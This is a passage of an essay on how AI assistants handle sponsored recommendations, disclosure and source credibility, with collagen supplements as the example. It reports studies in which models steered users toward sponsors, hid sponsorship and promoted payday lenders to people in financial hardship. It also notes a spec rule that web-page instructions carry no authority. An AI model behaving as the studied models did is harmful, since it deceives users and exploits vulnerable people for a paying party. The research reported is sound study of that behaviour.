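The researchers argue that the test still reveals something about the models themselves, because the wording encouraged them to favour sponsors without requiring it. Two rewordings gave similar results. But "please prioritize" is a fairly clear request, and a model that follows it may be doing what the website's employee would be expected to do. On that view, the website is responsible for the recommendation of the more expensive flight, while the model is responsible for hiding the sponsorship.

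Following instructions is a weaker excuse for the results in the last row of the table. In those tests, users said, for example, that they couldn't pay the rent or buy insulin for a younger brother, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost. The prompt asked models to promote these lenders only when they believed it was necessary for the user's benefit, so they could have declined and still followed the instruction, as Claude 4.5 Opus did. This result should worry anyone developing an assistant for a supplement shop. If the shop promotes a pre-workout powder high in stimulants, the assistant has to notice when the person asking takes medicine for high blood pressure.

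Telling a model to put customers first doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended fewer sponsored flights. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended more in nearly every case, often choosing the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Operators who add such an instruction have to test whether it works on their model.

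### Asking for a table

Users can also change the outcome. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open-weight models, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and added one sentence to the customer's request. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Sentence added to the request | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
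| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The title overstates the table's effect. The most effective sentence also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked almost as well without a table. Giving the model a clear criterion that the sponsor's flight couldn't meet probably helped most.

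Flights can be compared on an easily checked criterion, but skincare products often can't, and "best for my skin" leaves plenty of room to favour a sponsor. A user can still ask for checkable details, such as the price per gram or whether an independent laboratory has tested the product. But the user has to suspect a problem first, and asking this way won't protect someone who urgently needs rent money. In the payday loan test, the two OpenAI models promoted the lender in all 200 conversations.

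The replication also shows how easily such percentages change. Another AI model classified each reply, and the average rate for the same replies ranged from 47% to 71% depending on which model was used. The results for hidden sponsorship varied even more, with one model detecting it in 5% of replies and the other two in about a third. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, well below the 71% implied by the first study, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model between the studies. The large differences between the tested models are therefore more trustworthy than any single figure.

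### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people, none of them real customers, chose an e-book using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". The search page displayed these books prominently, but people who used it chose one 22.4% of the time, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did. Most participants didn't notice the steering, and labelling books as sponsored didn't significantly reduce its effect.

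Choosing an e-book is a matter of taste, so people may be easier to persuade about a novel than about a supplement they will take every day. But they also know far more about which novels they like than about which magnesium they need, so they could instead be easier to persuade about the supplement.

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 179 people used a chatbot that inserted personalised product mentions into its answers. Participants struggled to spot the ads and preferred the answers with hidden ones. A company that judged its answers only by user ratings could therefore conclude that hidden advertising had improved them.

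Together, the two experiments suggest that a label is necessary but not enough. The label discloses the payment, but the assistant has still used the conversation to learn what users want and present the sponsor's product as a match. An ad in a separate box at least doesn't change the advice.

### What the law already covers

Hidden sponsorship in an answer would probably be illegal in the United States. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in any medium, and Wu and colleagues point to a 2020 case against LendEDU, a site that compared financial products. The FTC said LendEDU presented its rankings as objective even though companies could pay for their positions. An assistant that put a paying collagen brand first without disclosing the payment would be doing much the same. The FTC has also objected to companies that wear people down with repeated prompts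 or obscure a product's real cost, and an assistant could do both in conversation.

In the EU, traders must disclose paid placement in the results they show for a consumer's online search. Lawmakers added that rule in 2019 with search engines and comparison sites in mind. The query "Which collagen powder should I buy?" is much the same in a search box or a chat, but a prose answer looks less like the list of results that the rule describes.

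These duties fall on the business that runs the assistant, whereas influencer disclosure rules apply to the person who posts. The business can't easily blame the software. When Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that didn't exist, the airline had to honour it.

### Free access and separate answers

OpenAI's main defence of advertising is that it pays for free access, and the argument has merit. ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), and is expensive to run. Many of those people couldn't afford a subscription, and a good free assistant with a labelled ad for face cream below its answers is better for them than a worse assistant or none.

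But this only justifies ads beside the answer, not selling places inside it. An assistant that recommends whoever pays is no longer giving people the advice that the ads were supposed to fund. Selling places would also divide users by income, because only people who could afford a subscription would get impartial advice.

The defence therefore depends on keeping ads and answers separate, and there is still little public evidence of that separation. OpenAI reported in March that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. These results show that users aren't annoyed, but they are weak evidence of separation, because people in the experiments mostly failed to notice when a chatbot was steering them. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model's accuracy if its maker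 had tuned it to earn advertising revenue. Users couldn't check for themselves, because they never see the answer ChatGPT would have given without the advertiser.

A randomised test could show whether ads affect ChatGPT's answers. Researchers would switch a brand's campaign on and off at random, ask ChatGPT the same questions throughout, and count how often the answer itself names the brand. Suppose the brand normally appears in 20% of answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%, they would need about 290 answers with the campaign on and 290 with it off. Detecting a rise to 22% would take about 6,500 of each. OpenAI could easily collect that many, though an outsider would struggle to.

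The test should include users who have interacted with ads. OpenAI says that viewing or clicking an ad doesn't add anything to ChatGPT's memory. But if a user asks ChatGPT about an ad and has the chat history setting on, later chats can draw on that conversation. A brand could appear in later answers this way without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

Switching campaigns on and off would miss a bias that was already in the model. If OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to favour advertisers, it would favour them on days without ads too, and possibly for subscribers who never see any. To rule this out, auditors would need to see what the training rewards and confirm that it doesn't reward ad clicks or sales. They could also track how often successive models recommend brands that started advertising, compared with similar brands that didn't. A rise only among the advertisers would be a warning sign, but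 auditors would also have to check whether those brands' products had improved, since companies often start advertising when they launch a better product.

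## Telling the user where a recommendation comes from

Once an assistant has judged its sources, it has to decide how much of that judgement to tell the user. In the collagen example, the user only wants to know whether to buy the powder, and a full account of the six sources could easily be longer than the answer.

### What an answer should carry

An answer that rests on outside sources can convey five things about them.

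| Element | In the collagen answer | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Who says it | A review of the trials | The kind of source in the sentence, its name and title in the citation |
| What they could know | The average effect on skin, but not which brand is best | In the sentence only if the source makes claims beyond its knowledge |
| What they stand to gain | Collagen companies paid for most of the trials | In the sentence if the answer relies on a claim that helps the payer, otherwise in the citation |
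| How far others agree independently | Nobody independent has compared the brands | In the sentence if sources disagree or share an origin |
| How sure the assistant is | "May" and "slightly" | In the wording of the claim itself |

The sentence should contain whatever could change the user's decision. The rest can go in the citation, where a curious user can find it.

When a mistake would cost little, do no harm and be easy to notice, the assistant can leave out most details about where a recommendation comes from. Someone who asks how to stop collagen powder clumping needs only "Stir it into a warm drink first" and perhaps a link to the forum thread that suggested it. But if the assistant recommends a particular milk frother because a paid post praised it, it should mention the payment in the same sentence, even if the frother costs only €10.

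### Few users open citations

A disclosure in a citation helps only the people who look there. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. The researchers counted only clicks on the first three cited links and collected the pages weeks after some of the searches, so they probably missed some clicks. But the true figure would have to be many times higher for a link to be a dependable place for a warning.

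People check sources somewhat more often when a study gives them a reason to. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted the answers. They could see a source's web address by hovering over its number, but they checked citations in about 10% of the answers that had any. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. Even with that task, they hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references for each assistant, and their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

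In *Seeing to Think* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people had an even stronger reason to open sources, because they had to write a short essay citing at least four. The assistant showed each person about 26 citations. People opened sources an average of 1.2 to 4.5 times, depending on the layout. They hovered over citations far more often, although some hovers were probably the mouse passing by.

The previews in that experiment showed a source's title, website and a short extract, which often wouldn't reveal that a brand had paid the speaker. A designer could add a line to the preview such as "A collagen brand paid for this video" without making the answer longer. That would help people at a computer, but phone users can't hover over a citation with a mouse, and spoken answers have no visible citations. The assistant therefore has to mention any payment that matters to the decision in the same sentence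 as the recommendation.

### Two answers to the collagen question

Suppose that the dermatologist's sponsor makes Powder A, which also tops the affiliate list, and that the influencer's discount code is for Powder B. An assistant could turn the six sources into this answer:

> Yes. Experts say collagen powder improves skin hydration, elasticity and wrinkles, and studies support this. Dermatologists recommend Powder A, which also tops lists of the best collagen powders. Powder B is a favourite in the fitness community. Both meet official safety rules, and users like how easily they mix.

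It could also write this one:

> Collagen may make your skin slightly better hydrated, but there's no good evidence that it reduces wrinkles. That comes from a review of the trials, most of which collagen companies paid for. I found no independent test showing that one brand works better than another, and almost everyone recommending a particular brand had a financial reason to. If you still want to try one, I'd look for a low price per gram and an independent lab test, and I'd check the label for fish if you're allergic to it. Forum users say Powder A clumps in cold drinks.

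| First answer | What is behind it | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts say", "studies support this" | One review, mostly of company-funded trials | Names the review and the funding, and separates hydration from wrinkles |
| "Dermatologists recommend Powder A" | One dermatologist, whom the maker paid | Recommends no brand and explains why |
| "Tops lists of the best collagen powders" | One list that earns commission | Covers it with the other financial interests |
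| "A favourite in the fitness community" | One influencer with a discount code | Covers it with the other financial interests |
| "Meet official safety rules" | A page on sellers' duties that mentions neither powder | Makes no such claim, and suggests a lab test |
| "Users like how easily they mix" | A forum thread with mixed comments | Reports the complaint about clumping |

The first answer is misleading largely because of its plurals. It describes one paid dermatologist as "dermatologists" and one paid influencer as a community, so two paid endorsements look like independent agreement. Adding a link to every sentence wouldn't correct that impression for the many users who never open links.

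The fish allergy warning in the second answer comes from the same paid dermatologist. The answer doesn't mention the fee there because the warning doesn't help the sponsor, but the citation should still disclose the fee.

The second answer is 99 words, about twice as long as the first, but it still leaves out a lot. If the user asks why the evidence is weak, the assistant can add that many of the trials tested collagen mixed with other active ingredients, as Grimes and Mahto point out. It can also say that most trials were short and that Batool and colleagues want future ones to last at least 24 weeks.

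### How the wording goes wrong

When an assistant writes "experts say", it often has only one source or has copied the phrase from a page that named nobody. A plural noun with a single link is a sign of this. Listing names would rarely help, because most users wouldn't recognise them. It is more useful to describe the source, as in "one dermatologist, in a video for a collagen brand". "Experts say" is fine when the link leads to a professional body's guideline and experts do agree, as they do that sunscreen helps prevent skin cancer.

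False balance is harder to spot because each half of the sentence can be true. For example, an assistant might write, "Trials found no reliable effect on wrinkles, but many users report smoother skin, so results vary." The word "but" presents the testimonials as a rival result, although users can't tell what caused the change and may overestimate it. *Dietary Collagen Supplementation as a Strategy for Skin Health* describes a trial in which women aged 45 to 60 took fish collagen for 12 weeks, and their own ratings improved more than the instrument readings did. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) reports that anecdotes can influence medical decisions even when people also have stronger statistics. The assistant should leave user reports out of the sentence about whether collagen reduces wrinkles.

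Some assistants may overcorrect by attaching "this source may be biased" to everything, including a product's price. A warning this general gives the user no information, and repeating it hides which claims depend on a paid speaker.

The assistant shows contempt when it judges the person instead of the claim, such as by telling a fan that "influencers aren't qualified to give health advice". That may be false, since the influencer could be a physiotherapist, and it makes the user less likely to listen. The Conversation explains that followers can feel they know an influencer personally, and that rejecting advice from someone like themselves may feel like rejecting their own community. A better reply would be "Her squat tips are sound, but the trials don't show that collagen powder reduces wrinkles, and she has a discount code for it."

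The last failure is citing a source that doesn't support the claim. An assistant might write "collagen improves skin hydration" and link to *Safety and Efficacy of a Hydrolyzed Collagen Formulation (HYCOS)*, where hydration rose about as much with the placebo. Changing "hydration" to "elasticity" would only partly fix the sentence. Some measures of elasticity improved more than with the placebo, but the product also contained the antioxidants vitamin E and glutathione, so we can't tell from the trial whether collagen was responsible.

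Such mismatches are common. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a 2025 audit in which about 30% of the individual claims from even a top system had no support in the cited sources. Newer systems may do better. Aral and colleagues propose linking every important claim to the exact passage that supports it, which would also make mismatches easier to catch.

### Whether users want more citations

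Developers often train and compare assistants using votes between pairs of answers, so the citations voters prefer can shape how assistants cite. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed such votes for assistants that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were linked to winning a vote almost as strongly as those that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

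Expert voters seem harder to impress. In *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared answers to questions about scientific literature and clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, then examined 12,249 of those votes, separating the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

diversity = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

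Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i, and Σ adds the results for all sources. Six citations to six different pages score 2.58. If five of the six go to one page, the score is 0.65.

An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Both effects are small. Adding citations without adding diversity largely means citing the same pages again, which readers may reasonably find tiresome, so the result conflicts less with the finding about ordinary users than it first seems to. In a second, much smaller set of votes, people also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

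Not all the evidence on scientific questions agrees. *OmniScientist* (2025), a project on AI systems for research, found that answers with more citations consistently got higher ratings, even when they discussed each reference only briefly.

A developer who trains on ordinary users' votes therefore risks teaching an assistant to pad its answers with links. Using an AI judge may not solve this. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than people did, although they couldn't open any of the sources. The diversity score doesn't reflect what the sources say either, so six pages that copied one press release would still get 2.58.

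Padding an answer with citations may not gain much trust. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but trusted five citations no more than one. Random citations earned less trust than valid ones. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, an experiment with 4,927 Americans, Li and Aral (2025) found instead that links raised trust equally whether or not they were valid. The results may differ because the random citations in the first experiment came from other people's questions and could look out of place, while an invented reference can look plausible.

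### How people respond to sources and labels

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), tested how much the apparent source of health advice matters. They showed 1,502 American adults advice to fictional patients and attributed it to a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. For questions about diet and chest pain, people rated the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13.

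Whether the advice matched people's expectations mattered about as much. They rated intuitive advice 3.46 and accurate but counterintuitive advice 3.12, and the gap was wider for chest pain than for diet. Someone whose feed is full of collagen testimonials may therefore doubt an accurate answer, whatever its source. Briefly explaining why the testimonials mislead would probably help more than adding another citation.

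The researchers removed participants who couldn't identify the source, so the source may matter less in everyday use, when people pay less attention. People who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the link was weak and didn't extend to ChatGPT. A general-purpose assistant therefore can't assume that people who distrust doctors will trust it instead.

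Labels seem to work only if they tell people something new. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a label, the chatbot shifted their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, the shift was 13.1 points, which is unsurprising because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When people also read what the chatbot was trying to do and how, the shift fell to 6.3 points, and they rated the chatbot about 5 points colder.

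A "Sponsored" label may not be enough to inform people either. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 55.5% of people chose a promoted book despite the label and a warning at the start. Books and policies are very different, so the two experiments can't prove that a fuller explanation works better than a label.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers on sponsored posts and programmes and found that disclosure lowered credibility and people's opinion of the brand. Merely recognising an advertisement made people remember the brand better but didn't change their opinion of it. Their opinion changed when they understood that the content was meant to persuade them. For an assistant, "the maker paid him to recommend it" is therefore probably better than "sponsored".

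Disclosing a sponsorship doesn't always put people off. Wang and Lee (2021), in *The impact of K-beauty social media influencers, sponsorship, and product exposure*, showed young Chinese consumers posts about Korean cosmetics. Overall, posts without a sponsorship notice did better, but the most persuasive posts came from non-celebrity influencers who showed the product and disclosed the sponsorship. Some people may reward honesty, which is fine, because disclosure is meant to inform buyers, not to stop them buying.

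Labels might also distract people from the content. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), readers trusted online comments more when a label attributed them to a human than when they had an AI label or no label. Without a label, readers felt slightly less confident when judging comments with faulty reasoning. With a label, this drop wasn't significant, but its size didn't differ significantly between labeled and unlabeled comments, so this is only weak evidence that labels distract people.

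Confidence signals are also hard to get right. Li and Aral coloured parts of AI answers to show the model's confidence, and trust fell. They conclude that this happens whether confidence is high or low. But one version marked only uncertain text and the other marked both uncertain and confident text, so the experiment can't show what marking only confident text would do. In a later paper with Zuo, they recommend confidence highlighting anyway, citing other research in which it reduced overreliance.

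Lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result, because people should trust a claim about wrinkles less if it is weak. The useful test is whether a label lowers trust in weak claims more than in strong ones, and an average trust score can't show that. None of these studies tested the case that matters most here, in which a neutral assistant tells people that someone else was paid.

### When the user asks for less

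When a user asks "What does this influencer recommend?" about collagen powders, the assistant should report the influencer's opinion accurately: "She recommends Powder B and has a discount code for it." It should mention the discount code because the user may never see the original post. It shouldn't go on to discuss collagen trials, since the user didn't ask whether collagen works.

The assistant should say more if following the advice could do serious harm. If the influencer recommends injecting BPC-157, for example, the reply should mention that hardly anyone has studied it in humans. The assistant should also check that the account is genuine, because The Conversation mentions reports of AI-generated "doctors" giving dubious health advice to millions of people.

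If a user already owns the powder and asks how much to take, the assistant should give the dose on the label and any relevant warning. Who paid the influencer no longer matters much, and bringing it up may only make the user feel foolish.

The payment matters again if the user can still return the tub or is about to reorder. In the e-book experiment, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. When they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. People rarely reverse a choice, so it is better to tell them about a payment before they buy.

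### Length and detail on request

Describing all five elements for all six collagen sources, at about 15 words per element, would take 450 words, or nearly two minutes of reading. Many users would skip the description and miss the sentence about wrinkles. The extra 50 words in the better of the two answers take about 12 seconds to read.

The case for giving details only on request is that people need different details. One user is choosing a €30 powder for fun, while another takes medicine and worries about side effects. A short answer lets each of them ask about what matters to them. Showing every source from the start also has drawbacks. In a study by He and Liu, a permanent sidebar of sources helped people write better-reasoned essays when the assistant gave many citations, but made their essays worse when it gave few. They estimated that the sidebar worked better than a collapsed list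 only after roughly 20 citations, far more than an answer about collagen needs.

People can ask only about what they suspect. A user who reads "dermatologists recommend Powder A" has no reason to ask whether someone paid for the recommendation. Giving details only on request therefore works well for the number of trials or the name of a journal, but badly for a payment behind a recommendation.

If a user says "just tell me which one to buy", the assistant can say only "I'd pick the cheapest one with an independent lab test, because nobody has shown that any brand works better." That needs no disclosure, because it doesn't rely on anyone who was paid. If the assistant recommends a powder because of the dermatologist's video, it should still briefly mention the fee, however short the answer.

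## Who holds an assistant to account for judging credibility

Even an assistant that names every payment behind its advice has already decided which sources to read and which to believe.

### What exactly is worrying

A doctor with a mistaken view of collagen misleads a few thousand patients over a career, and some of them will ask another doctor. The same mistake in an AI assistant can mislead far more people. ChatGPT reaches over a billion people a week, and a handful of assistants serve most of the people who ask AI for advice. Their developers don't publish how the models rank sources, and creators who are ranked low have no way to appeal.

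Search engines and newspaper editors also rank sources without giving them a way to appeal. But a search page still shows the lower-ranked results, and a rival newspaper has different editors. An assistant condenses the sources it chooses into one paragraph, and other assistants may choose the same ones, since Khan and colleagues found that models with strong source preferences tend to prefer the same sources.

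Suppose each of two assistants wrongly dismisses a good source with probability p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (rho). Then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong 1% of the time, so asking the second exposes nine in ten of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong 8.2% of the time, and asking the second exposes fewer than two in ten. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why competition between assistants may correct few mistakes.

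*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that people who think a chatbot draws on all available knowledge may defer to it instead of checking what it says. The paper also analyses conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and some participants dismissed it as gullible for trusting official sources. Hiding how an assistant ranks sources therefore harms both groups, because users who trust it can't check the ranking and users who distrust it can't be shown that the ranking is fair.

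### Defer, present or assess

People who accept this worry still disagree about what an assistant should do. It could defer to recognised institutions, present the competing voices and let the user judge, or assess the claims and ignore who made them. Collagen is one test of these positions, but a fair comparison also needs a well-documented case in which the institutions were wrong, such as their advice on peanuts.

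In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies before the age of three. British officials had given similar advice in 1998. The Academy dropped its recommendation in 2008 for lack of evidence. That year, researchers reported that 1.85% of Jewish schoolchildren in Britain were allergic to peanuts, compared with 0.17% in Israel, where babies commonly ate peanut snacks. In LEAP, a randomised trial of 640 high-risk babies published in 2015, 17.2% of those who avoided peanuts were allergic to them at the age of five, compared with 3.2% of those who ate them. The old advice had probably caused some peanut allergies.

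The best argument for deferring to institutions rests on their legitimacy more than their accuracy. A public agency has a mandate, publishes its reasons and answers to courts and legislators, while an AI company has no mandate to decide which dermatologist is right. Deferring also works tolerably well for collagen in Europe, where the European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2013 that a manufacturer had not shown that its collagen peptides improve skin elasticity and so reduce wrinkles. But that opinion predates most of the trials, and American regulators don't assess whether supplements work before they are sold. An assistant that deferred to institutions in 2003 would have given worried parents the wrong advice about peanuts, as most paediatricians did. Deference also doesn't settle what an assistant should say when official bodies disagree or change their advice without new evidence.

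Presenting the voices without judging between them appeals to people who think no company should settle disputes for a billion users. It gives patients and small creators a hearing, and it might have told parents in 2003 that Israeli families did the opposite of what American doctors advised. But a parent whose baby had severe eczema would still have had to decide what to feed the baby. The approach does worse for collagen, because most of the people recommending a brand have something to sell, and a neutral list of their opinions would make the sellers' side look like the majority. The assistant also can't avoid judging, because someone has to choose which six voices out of thousands appear and in what order.

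Assessing claims is the fairest way to treat an unknown creator who has good evidence. It also gives the best answer on collagen, where the trials are public and their funding matters more than who cites them. In 2003, an assistant that looked for the evidence behind the peanut advice would have found very little. That would have justified calling the advice uncertain, but not telling parents to do the opposite. Even after 2015, an assistant that repeated only LEAP's headline result could have endangered a baby who reacted strongly to a skin test, because the trial excluded such babies.

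The weakness of this approach is that it makes the assistant the judge of credibility. Models have accepted impossible statistics from a confident analyst, and a mistake like that would reach every user. Many claims, such as whether a cream stings, can't be checked.

An assistant should assess a claim itself when the evidence is available and it can understand that evidence. When it can't, and a mistake could do serious harm, it should rely on institutions and give the date and basis of their advice. On questions of taste, comfort and cost, it should present what different people say. It also has to tell the user which of these it did, because "the trials show" and "the regulator advises" can be wrong in different ways and need different corrections.

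### Systems that rate sources in public

Several organisations already judge credibility for large audiences, and most of them are more open about it than AI developers are.

| System | Who decides | What the public can see | How to contest a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's list of perennial sources | Volunteer editors, by discussion | The criteria, the verdicts and the discussions behind them | Start a new discussion with new evidence |
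| NewsGuard | Journalists employed by a private company | The criteria and their weights, though most full reports are for subscribers | Reply before a poor rating appears, or fix the problem and ask for a new review |
| Google's search quality rater guidelines | Outside raters score sample results, and Google decides the ranking | The guidelines, but not the ranking formula | No appeal against an ordinary ranking, though a site can ask Google to review a manual penalty |
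| X's Community Notes | Volunteers, whose ratings a formula combines | The notes, the ratings and the code | Rate the note as unhelpful, or ask for further review as the post's author |

Wikipedia's list covers sources that editors have argued about repeatedly. Editors grade these sources from generally reliable to deprecated, the grade they gave the British tabloid the *Daily Mail* in 2017. They link each entry to the arguments behind it, and a grade can depend on the subject. They state that a source's absence from the list means only that nobody has discussed it enough. That is a good rule for an assistant, which will have no information about most creators. The list's weakness is that the grades are set by volunteers who have time to argue, and on the English list they argue in English.

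NewsGuard scores news and information sites out of 100. A site gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, but only 7.5 for labelling advertising and 7.5 for disclosing its ownership and financing. A supplement site that did neither could still score 85. Those weights may suit newspapers, but they would work badly in a field full of affiliate lists. NewsGuard's right of reply is easier to adopt. Its analysts contact a publisher before criticising it and include the response in their report.

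NewsGuard has faced political pressure despite its openness. Conservative critics accuse it of bias against right-wing outlets, which it denies. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, soon to become chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, questioned technology companies about their work with NewsGuard. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's documents as part of an investigation into advertising boycotts. The FTC also allowed two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge only under conditions that NewsGuard says prevent the merged company from using its ratings. NewsGuard sued the FTC in 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for protected speech.

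Whoever is right about the bias, the dispute shows a risk for assistants. A government with power over a company can use "accountability" to demand favorable treatment for its allies. Outside scrutiny is therefore safer if several independent bodies share it than if one agency controls it.

In its guidelines, Google asks raters to consider a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, and to treat trust as the most important. Google added experience in December 2022, so a moisturiser review can now score well because the reviewer has used the product. Google uses the raters' scores to test changes to its ranking, not to set any page's position, so a site owner can read the guidelines closely and still not know why the site fell.

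Community Notes rates short corrections to posts instead of rating the people who posted them. It shows a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The basic formula predicts how helpful rater u will find note n:

rating(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ (mu) is the average rating, i(u) is how generous the rater is, and f(u) and f(n) are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The note's helpfulness once viewpoint is accounted for is i(n), which has to reach about 0.40 for X to show the note. Suppose μ is 0.2, i(n) is 0.1, f(n) is 0.6 and the raters are of average generosity. A rater with viewpoint +1 would rate the note 0.9, and one with viewpoint −1 would rate it −0.3. X wouldn't show the note, however many raters with viewpoint +1 loved it, because i(n) is only 0.1.

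This makes a one-sided campaign harder, but agreement across viewpoints isn't proof that a note is correct. The viewpoints the formula identifies tend to be political, and people on the left and right can share a false belief about collagen. The system is also slow, and most proposed notes never appear.

### What AI developers publish

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the document around five values, two of which bear on sources. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge and actions and to admit its doubts. Human agency requires it to help people reach their own decisions and act on them. A developer could cite these two values to support deferring to sources, presenting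 them or assessing them, so the values don't determine which sources an assistant should believe.

The Spec uses "authority" to rank instructions. OpenAI's rules come before a developer's, which come before a user's. The 2025 version gives search results and other tool outputs no authority by default. ChatGPT therefore shouldn't follow an instruction on a web page to recommend a powder, but the rule doesn't help it decide whether the page's claims about wrinkles are true.

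Other rules in that version come closer. By default, the model shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, but a developer can override this rule with an explicit instruction. Knowing about a fee behind a recommendation can easily change that understanding. The model may also say that a practice has no supporting evidence, as long as it doesn't condemn the practice wholesale or try to persuade the user. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions like "Which collagen removes wrinkles fastest?"

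In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Judging sources involves many difficult cases, so an example in which a sponsored dermatologist and an unpaid coach disagree would be more informative than another paragraph about honesty.

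OpenAI describes the Spec as a tool for accountability because it helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". It mostly doesn't do that yet for source rankings. If ChatGPT consistently ranked American hospitals above German ones as sources, an outsider couldn't tell from the Spec whether OpenAI intended it.

One of OpenAI's red-line principles, which Mowshowitz reports are unchanged, is that people should have transparency into the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. A fixed preference for certain health sources would seem to count as an important rule. But this commitment covers OpenAI's own consumer products, and outside developers are only encouraged to follow it. In November 2026 OpenAI began offering those developers healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. The notice, reproduced in Releasebot's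 *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, gives no criteria for what the index includes, even though that selection determines what thousands of health apps can cite.

Publishing an assistant's rules also helps only as long as the company keeps doing it. One objection on the LessWrong page for *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* is that a company could publish its full rules today and start keeping the real ones secret next year without breaking any promise. The person who raised it also wants the commitment to publish to cover models that companies use only internally.

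Anthropic takes a clearer position on institutions in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It also asks Claude to be sceptical of low-quality websites, but leaves Claude to judge which ones those are. Claude is also meant to protect users' independent thinking, partly because an AI that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on what society believes. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Good character may handle an unforeseen case better than a rule would, but an outsider can more easily show that a model broke a rule than that it lacked good judgement.

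Anthropic also publishes, in *System Prompts*, the standing instructions it gives Claude in its own apps. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 tells Claude to present the best case for a position when asked and to end with opposing views or factual disputes. These even-handedness rules cover arguments, but not how to weigh a forum's credibility against a clinic's. Claude can also tell a dissatisfied user to press the "thumbs down" button, but a creator whom Claude has misdescribed to someone else can't press it because they aren't part of that conversation.

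### The people being judged

Small sources are sometimes right when official-looking ones are wrong. In December 2020 INCIDecoder, a skincare ingredient website with no institutional backing, published laboratory tests it had commissioned of a popular Korean sunscreen labelled SPF 50+. The tests, which others could repeat, measured its protection at about SPF 19, and the maker, Purito, stopped selling it. An assistant that always ranked a manufacturer's certified label above an enthusiast's website would have kept telling people they were well protected.

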